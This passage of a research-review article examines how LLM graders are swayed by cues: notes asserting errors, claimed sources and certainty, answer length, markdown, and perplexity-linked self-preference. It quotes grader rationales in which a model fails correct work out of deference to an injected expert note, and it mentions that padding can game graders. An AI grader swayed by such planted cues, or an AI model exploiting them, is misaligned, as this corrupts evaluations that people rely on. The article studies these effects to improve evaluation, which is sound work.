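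To find out which part of the note mattered, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 records of failed attempts and had it mark which of seven or nine types of error each contained. They measured the share of the unmarked types that it added after reading a note. If it marked two of seven types without a note and five with one, it had added three of the five unmarked types, an effect of 60%.

| What varied in the note | Effect |
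|---|---|
| An expert's claim | asserts the errors 65%, says they should be checked 22% |
| Source of an assertion | expert 80%, reviewer 69%, no named source 62%, automated checker 54%, earlier language-model grader 38% |
| Certainty of an assertion | "definitely" 62%, "likely" 41%, "appearing to" 35%, "possibly" 22% |

The researchers also used a placebo note, matched for length, as a sham edit. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as the placebo, so neither extra text nor the mere mention of an expert can explain the large effects. The assertion that the work contained errors mattered most.

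The ranking of sources is less certain than the effect of assertion. Two differently worded notes in which an expert asserted the errors had effects of 65% and 80%, a gap as large as some of the gaps between sources. The note from an earlier language-model grader was also worded slightly differently from the others, which may explain part of its lower figure.

Brown and colleagues attribute any change between the two majority verdicts to the note, but a majority of three runs can also vary by chance. If a grader is right 80% of the time on a task, a majority of three will be right about 90% of the time. A second set of three runs without a note would then overturn about one correct verdict in ten. Such noise can't plausibly account for Opus 4.7's 38%, but it may explain part of the 8% that the researchers found with a much weaker note, whose writer admitted to only skimming the work. A second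 set of runs without a note would have measured the noise directly. The noise was probably small for Sonnet 4.6 on software repair, where even the confident note overturned only 10 of 393 correct verdicts.

The rationales in this study sometimes mentioned the cue. In one database task, the grader confirmed that all 200 customer records had been added, then failed the work and wrote that it deferred to the expert. Other rationales showed no sign of the note's influence. One answer called a museum's Chinese fiddle a "huqin", while the museum called it an "erhu", which is a type of huqin. In a run without the note, the grader called this a minor inaccuracy and passed the answer, but with the note it called the same detail factually incorrect and failed the answer. Someone who read only the second rationale would probably think the grader was just being strict.

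### Length and formatting

Cues inside an answer are harder to test than labels because changing them can also change the answer's quality. This problem predates language models. In the 1960s, Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade predicted human grades from measurable features such as word count. Page presented these features as stand-ins for qualities that a computer could not measure. Such a grader can agree well with teachers as long as better writers tend to write more, but it may also reward a pupil who pads an essay.

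*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested how length and formatting affect graders' verdicts while trying to keep the content fixed. The length test used 50 pairs, each with an answer and a version about 2.8 times as long that elaborated without adding facts. The formatting test paired plain prose with the same content in markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold type. Graders could declare a tie. The table shows the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other, so 0 means no overall preference and 1 means the grader always chose the longer or formatted version.

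| Grader | Preference for longer version | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs and few ties, the standard error of a length score would be about 0.14. The scores for GPT-4o and Claude are therefore consistent with no length preference, while those for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are probably not due to chance.

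Another 25 pairs compared a complete answer with one cut to about 40% of its length. The five graders chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. They could evidently detect missing content, but some also rewarded extra words that added nothing. If the test had used only these pairs, this preference for extra words would have looked like good judgement about completeness.

Other comparisons confirm that the preference for length varies between graders. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless padding to answers and found a length bias of 0.547 in a very small Qwen3 model but about 0.13 in the stronger MiniMax models. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of four graders had a length-related bias and the fourth, Skywork, did not.

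Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so preferring it is not necessarily a mistake. Soumik therefore had two people judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the graders and 53% for GPT-4o. This suggests the four graders gave formatting more weight than people would, although two people are too few to represent readers in general.

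### Text that the grader finds predictable

A grader may also favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that the grader can predict well. This would tend to benefit its own answers and those of closely related models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues, which found that graders gave higher scores to low-perplexity text regardless of who wrote it.

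Newer studies suggest that perplexity explains at most part of such preferences. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 verdicts from four families of open models on each other's answers. Graders favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, compared with how other graders treated the same family. Adjusting for the probability the grader assigned to each answer reduced this estimated preference by 61%. The researchers present this as a description of the data, not as proof that predictability causes the preference.

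Some preferences remain when perplexity is similar. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between differences in log perplexity and a grader's preferences. At the same perplexity difference, the grader was more likely to choose an English answer if the alternative was in Chinese than if it was also in English. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined the quarter of outputs that were most predictable to each grader. Graders still favoured their own outputs on a coding benchmark, with a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no self-preference. On a health benchmark, the ratio was only 1.03.

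Most of this evidence is correlational, and predictable text may simply be better. For example, a correct solution to a programming problem may be more predictable to a strong model than a wrong one. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* also reports Chen and colleagues' finding that, on tasks with checkable answers, most of strong graders' preference for their own answers was justified because those answers were right.

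Using two graders would help separate familiarity from quality. An evaluator could write each answer in two ways, one more predictable to grader A and the other more predictable to grader B. If each grader gave a higher score to the wording that was more predictable to it, a general difference in quality could not explain both results. The evaluator would still need to check that the wordings did not differ in another property that affects the two graders' scores differently, such as formality.

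### When a cue is a fair reason

Some of these cues may be legitimate evidence of quality. Longer answers are often more complete, an explanation of a medical treatment from 1950 is probably out of date, and an expert's opinion is normally worth considering. Brown and colleagues found that notes contradicting Sonnet 4.6's verdicts corrected about as many errors as they introduced. In their mitigation test, a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut the share of correct verdicts that became wrong from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that became right from 30% to 12%.

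The reply is reasonable, but it addresses whether a grader should use a cue. A shift after a label swap is evidence that the grader does use it, whether or not it should. Whether that use is acceptable depends on the grader's purpose and on whether the cue adds information to the rest of its input. Length adds little when the whole answer is available, because the grader can check for missing content directly. A date could help if the grader can't otherwise determine whether the facts are current.

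A cue that is usually helpful can also fail when the mix of answers changes. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied graders that judge answers about images and tend to favour the more informative answer, even if it is wrong. The graders' accuracy was above 65% when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, but fell to slightly above chance when it was wrong in half of them. Always choosing the more informative answer would have given accuracies of 68% and 50%. People who know that a grader rewards length or detail can cause the same kind of change by padding their answers.

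If a developer thinks recency is a fair criterion, they should include it in the rubric and state when it applies. The label should then matter for questions whose answers may have changed since 1950, and hardly at all for stories. Some results from Marioriyad and colleagues partly fit this pattern. GPT-4o's recency shift was 30 points on factual answers and 16 on stories, and Llama 3's was 37 and 14. But Gemma 3's was 37 and 31, and Qwen3's was 32 and 29. Concern about outdated facts does not easily explain those shifts on stories, or Claude 3 Haiku's 71-point shift.
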